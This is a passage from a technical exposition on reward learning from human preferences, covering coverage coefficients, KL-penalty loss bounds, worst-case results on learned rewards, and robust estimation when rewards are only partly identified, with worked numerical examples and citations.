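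Repeating this with more data shows which kind of bound is plausible. When the number of comparisons increases from 10,000 to 1 million, the weight error should fall by a factor of about 10 under a Lipschitz lower bound, but could fall by as little as a factor of 3.2 under a square-root bound. If the error levels off while the predictions keep improving, the data probably don't determine the weights.

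Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the lower bound, so the developer should check that the learned weights fit the choices at least as well as w* does. If they fit worse, the optimiser hasn't found the best fit, and the developer can infer little about m from the distance to w*.

The choice of w* also matters. A random w* usually makes every hidden unit active, which is the easy case. A w* that leaves some units unused is a harder and probably more realistic test. Even this test favours the assumption, because the planted reward lies in W by construction and real human preferences may not.

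## What can be proved about a reward model without the assumption?

Guarantees about how well a policy performs usually don't require recovering the true reward's weights. If the learned reward is close to the true one on the responses that matter, a policy trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. In the one-unit ReLU network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lead to the same policy because they give the same rewards. Ensuring that the learned reward is close is difficult because the responses that matter include those the policy picks after training, which may be rare in the data.

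### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the learned reward R̂ is within ε of the true reward R* for every response, and a policy picks the response a with the highest learned reward. If b is the truly best response, then

R*(b) ≤ R̂(b) + ε ≤ R̂(a) + ε ≤ R*(a) + 2ε,

so the policy loses at most 2ε. For example, let ε = 0.1, let two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0.81, and let their learned rewards be 0.9 and 0.91. The policy picks the second response and loses 0.19. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, so we can subtract it before computing ε.

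When a policy acts repeatedly with discount factor γ, reward errors of at most ε' per step add up to at most ε'/(1 − γ), so the policy that is best under R̂ loses at most 2ε'/(1 − γ). Equivalently, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) state in *Value Alignment Verification*, the loss is at most ε from every starting state if the two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2. For ε = 1, this limit is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The result holds for any transition probabilities, so the same reward error gives the same guarantee in a new environment.

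Rewards can also be far apart and still lead to the right policy. For linear rewards, Brown and colleagues prove that a robot is exactly aligned with a person if its weights satisfy a list of strict inequalities, one for each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action. If the only choice is between outcomes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the person prefers the first, the robot needs only w₁ > w₂, and the weights (1, 0) and (50, 3) both satisfy this. In a driving simulation with a synthetic human, one test of this kind classified every robot correctly with six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

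Some common training data show only how responses rank. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies pairs in which the preferred response is the best of N samples from a base model. If the rejected response is another independent sample and data are unlimited, Bradley–Terry training gives a reward of about (N − 1) log q plus a constant, where q is the share of the base model's responses that are worse. With N = 4, a response better than 90% of the others scores 3 log 2 ≈ 2.1 higher than one better than 45%, whether their true rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. The learned reward may therefore be far from the true one, but it still gives the best response the highest score.

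### Errors measured on the data

Preference data limit a reward model's root-mean-square error, but not its largest error. A proof that uses this limit to bound a policy's loss also needs *coverage*, a limit on how much more often the policy picks a response than the data contain it. If this ratio is at most C, the mean-square reward error under the policy is at most C times the mean-square error on the data. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data and C = 100, the root-mean-square error under the policy is at most 0.1. With C = 1,000,000, the limit is 10, which is probably useless.

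In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtract the data-collecting policy's average reward on each prompt, which removes any per-prompt constant. They show that a small error in these centred rewards, together with coverage, limits the trained policy's loss. For two responses sampled independently from the data-collecting policy, the mean-square error in their reward difference is exactly twice the mean-square error in the centred rewards. So if D is the root-mean-square error in reward differences, the root-mean-square error in the centred rewards is D/√2.

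Lee and colleagues also bound the centred error for a learner that fits the differences between numerical ratings. The true reward may include any function of the prompt, as long as one of the candidate reward functions captures the rest. For example, the root-mean-square centred error is at most about 0.09 with 95% confidence when there are 1,000 candidates with values between −1 and 1, ratings between −10 and 10 with a noise variance of 1, and 100,000 prompts with four responses each. For a learner that fits the ratings themselves, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data if no candidate captures the prompt's effect.

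As with linear rewards, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover the policy it is meant to match. A learner that just maximises the learned reward needs data that cover every policy it might choose. As *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out, covering one policy in a class is never harder than covering all of them, and it can be much easier. If the best response makes up 10% of the data and the rarest 0.001%, the coverage coefficient is 10 for the policy that always picks the best response and 100,000 for the whole class.

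### The coverage coefficient of a reward class

These ratios of probabilities ignore what the learner knows about the form of the reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a coefficient that takes it into account. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known class, such as the functions that a particular neural network can represent. For each reward function r in the class, they divide

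- the amount by which r underestimates the target policy's advantage in expected reward over a fixed reference distribution, by
- the root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on the compared pairs.

The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of this ratio in the class, or zero if none is positive.

Their algorithm, FREEHAND, chooses a policy pessimistically, like that of Zhu and colleagues, but its confidence set contains reward functions instead of weight vectors. The set includes every function that fits the recorded choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. FREEHAND scores each policy by its lowest advantage over the reference distribution under any function in the set. With high probability, the set contains the true reward and all its members are within a small distance ρ of that reward, as measured by D.

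The chosen policy then loses at most Cρ relative to the target. The chosen policy's true advantage is at least its score, which is at least the target's score. The target's score is its advantage under some reward function in the set, and by the definition of C, this is at most Cρ below the target's true advantage.

For linear rewards, C has the same form as the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' penalty, √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z is now the difference in average features between the target policy and the reference distribution. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, C = 1 if the target policy is better only in accuracy (z = (1, 0)), and C = 10 if it differs only in length (z = (0, 1)). With ρ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A proof that divided by m = 0.1 would give a bound of 0.5 in both cases.

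C can also be finite when m is zero, because it depends only on the reward functions, not on their weights. In the one-unit ReLU network with positive input weights, suppose people compare x = 1 with x = 0, and the target policy picks x = 2 while the reference picks x = 0. An error in the slope of the reward changes the difference between the rewards at x = 2 and x = 0 twice as much as the difference between those at x = 1 and x = 0, so C = 2. The unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the reward function, which makes m zero but does not affect C.

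C depends heavily on the class. Suppose each trajectory consists of 20 choices between two actions, the data contain random trajectories, and the target policy always takes the first action. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, C is about 720, because only about one trajectory in a million matches the target. If the reward is a sum of 20 terms, one per choice, C is only about 3.2. A more flexible class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it requires broader data coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that this kind of coverage is necessary, and that the requirement can be stricter than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step.

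FREEHAND's final step is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on the reward functions with a penalty. Developers can't compute C directly for most neural networks, because it depends on the unknown true reward and requires a search over the whole class of reward functions. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a similar coefficient for squared errors. If that coefficient equals 100, the root-mean-square error can be ten times as large under the optimal policy as on the data.

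### Policies with a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually train the policy to maximise the learned reward minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from the base model. For a reward function r, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(r/λ).

If rewards lie between −B and B, the penalty limits the change in each probability to a factor of at most e^(2B/λ). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses a bound of this form. The penalty therefore provides coverage automatically, but the factor grows exponentially in 1/λ. For B = 1, it is 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.2.

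Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, turn this into a bound on performance. Let J(r) be the expected *true* reward of the best policy for r under the penalty. Their Proposition 4 states that, for each prompt and any two reward functions r and s with values between −B and B,

|J(r) − J(s)| ≤ (e^(2B/λ)/λ) × SD(R*) × D(r, s),

where SD(R*) is the standard deviation of the true reward over the base model's responses, and D is the root-mean-square difference between r and s over the same responses. Setting s = R* bounds the loss from using a learned reward instead of the true one, at the same λ.

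With B = 1, SD(R*) = 0.5 and D = 0.05, the bound is:

| λ | e^(2B/λ)/λ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 | 2,750 |

True rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the last two rows are useless. The proof uses only the standard deviation of r − s, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect the result. If the compared responses are independent samples from the base model, the data limit this same standard deviation.

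Comparisons that leave out some kinds of pairs don't limit D. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe data in which people compare reasoned answers only with reasoned answers, and direct answers only with direct answers. If we add 10 to the reward of every reasoned answer and subtract 10 from the reward of every direct answer, all the predicted choices in this data stay the same, but D becomes 10.

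Proposition 4 also gives a reason to average several reward models. If their errors are independent and have mean zero, the root-mean-square error of the mean of n models shrinks as 1/√n, so 25 models with errors of 0.05 give an average with an error of about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. The developer has to average the scores, not the weights, because the midpoint of two equivalent weight vectors can give a very different reward. In the earlier example, it tripled the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't test their results on ensembles experimentally.

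### Small training error and large loss

The exponential factor isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose one harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model and a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it a reward of 1. Every other response has a true and learned reward of 0. The root-mean-square error is only 0.02. After tuning, the policy gives the harmful response 0.03% of the time at λ = 1, 1.5% at λ = 0.2 and 69% at λ = 0.1.

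Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when this can happen. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They measure reward error as the average absolute error divided by the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution *safe* for a maximum error ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

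With finitely many states and actions, any distribution that gives every state–action pair a positive probability is safe if ε is small enough. Fluri and colleagues show that it suffices to have

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of policy values)/(range of rewards) × (smallest probability) × L,

and that this limit is at most a factor of √2 below the best possible. The range of policy values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards. With a million state–action pairs and L = 0.1, ε therefore has to be below about 0.00000007, which is impractical.

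The negative result fixes ε in advance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the data give a total probability below ε to everything that policy does. The proof uses a reward that equals the true reward except on what this policy does, where it is raised to the maximum. The average error stays below ε because the change affects so little of the data, but the bad policy is optimal under this altered reward.

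For example, let ε = 1%, and suppose harmful answers in some unusual style make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model that gives these answers the top score has an error of at most 0.5%, yet a policy that always produces them is optimal under that model. If there are 100 such styles with no answers in common, no data distribution is safe, because at least one style must make up 1% or less of the data.

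A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't remove the problem. For general penalties, the theorem applies when some deterministic policy has the worst possible regret and its actions have a probability of at most ε/(1 + C) in the data, where C is a constant that depends on the environment, the penalty and L. If C = 99 and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.01%. For Bradley–Terry training with a KL penalty, the condition is that every prompt has a low-reward response that the base model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

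This last result is consistent with Proposition 4 because it allows learned rewards of any size. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a billion, λ = 0.2 and all other learned rewards are 0. Giving the harmful response a learned reward of 4.1 raises its probability to about a half. If the developer clips rewards to lie between −1 and 1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely, so the probability stays below 0.003%. Clipping therefore protects against extremely rare harmful responses, but not against moderately rare ones like the earlier example with a probability of one in 10,000.

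These worst-case theorems prove that a bad reward model exists, but not that training would find it. Fluri and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems right.

A bi-Lipschitz assumption wouldn't rule out these failures, because it can be true and still give too weak a guarantee to help. For example, with one weight per response, a response with a probability of one in a million gives m = 0.001, so in a one-step choice the transfer argument can multiply the reward error by up to 1,000.

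### Keeping every reward that fits

When several rewards fit the data, a learner can keep all of them and make the choice whose largest loss across them is smallest. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach for any use of a reward. The user specifies the possible choices and the loss from each choice under each reward. The method returns that choice and its largest loss, which indicates whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

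In the example, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the task is to estimate how much more reward one driving policy would give her than another. The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions that fit six demonstrations and comparisons allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits could be off by up to 1.64.

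The robust choice halves the worst-case error, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the data don't establish which policy Alice prefers. Reporting the estimate of 0.20 without its error limit would hide this uncertainty.

When a learner chooses a policy, the result depends on whether it maximises worst-case reward or minimises worst-case regret. Suppose a safe response is worth 0, and a risky one is worth between −1 and 3 under the rewards that fit the data. A learner that maximises worst-case reward picks the safe response, with a regret of up to 3, while one that minimises worst-case regret picks the risky response, with a regret of at most 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that its bound for worst-case reward depends on how well the data cover a policy by itself, while its bound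 for worst-case regret depends only on how well they cover the differences between that policy and plausible alternatives.

Lazzati and Metelli's approach can also estimate the reward itself. The robust estimate is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains every reward that fits the data, and this centre may not itself fit the data. Without a lower bound, the same approach can estimate weights badly. If the data determine only that w² = 1, then w could be 1 or −1, and the robust estimate is 0, which is off by 1 in either case. The ReLU weights (t, 1/t) all give the same reward but are unbounded, so no estimate of them has a finite worst-case error.

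### Which purposes need the weights

The purposes differ in what a proof has to establish:

| Purpose | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | The right ranking of those responses |
| Limiting the loss of a trained policy | A small reward distance and coverage of the relevant policies |
| Comparing two policies | A narrow range of answers among the rewards that fit |
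| Reading the weights as a person's priorities | A lower bound on reward distance, at least for the priorities in question |
| Measuring how priorities change | The same lower bound at both times |

Reading a model's weights as people's priorities requires more than accurate prediction. In the earlier example, where length and formatting are correlated at 0.99, a model could predict choices well and still give weight to formatting when people don't care about it.

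Some questions about a person's priorities can be answered without the full lower bound. In that example, a reward model with an error of 0.05 gives the sum of the two weights to within 0.05, but their difference only to within 0.71. The data therefore show how much the person cares about length and formatting together, but not how much they care about each. For a linear reward, the error in any combination c·w is at most √(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) times the reward error, so only the directions that affect the combination need good coverage.

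Measuring change over time can double the error. Suppose a developer fits a linear model to someone's choices in January and again in June, with a reward error of 0.05 each time. If m = 0.1, each estimate of the weights can be off by up to 0.5, so the weights can appear to move by up to 1.0 even if the person hasn't changed. With m = 1, the apparent movement is at most 0.1.

The upper bound is enough to show that the true weights changed. If the two learned rewards are 0.5 apart, the true rewards must be at least 0.4 apart, and with M = 1.41 the true weights must have moved by at least 0.28. The lower bound is needed to put an upper limit on how far they moved.

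A neural reward model's priorities are usually better measured from its scores than from its parameters. The developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in length, or only in formatting, and see how the learned reward changes. Swapping or rescaling hidden units doesn't affect the result. The measurement is only as accurate as the model is on those pairs, so the training data have to cover similar comparisons.
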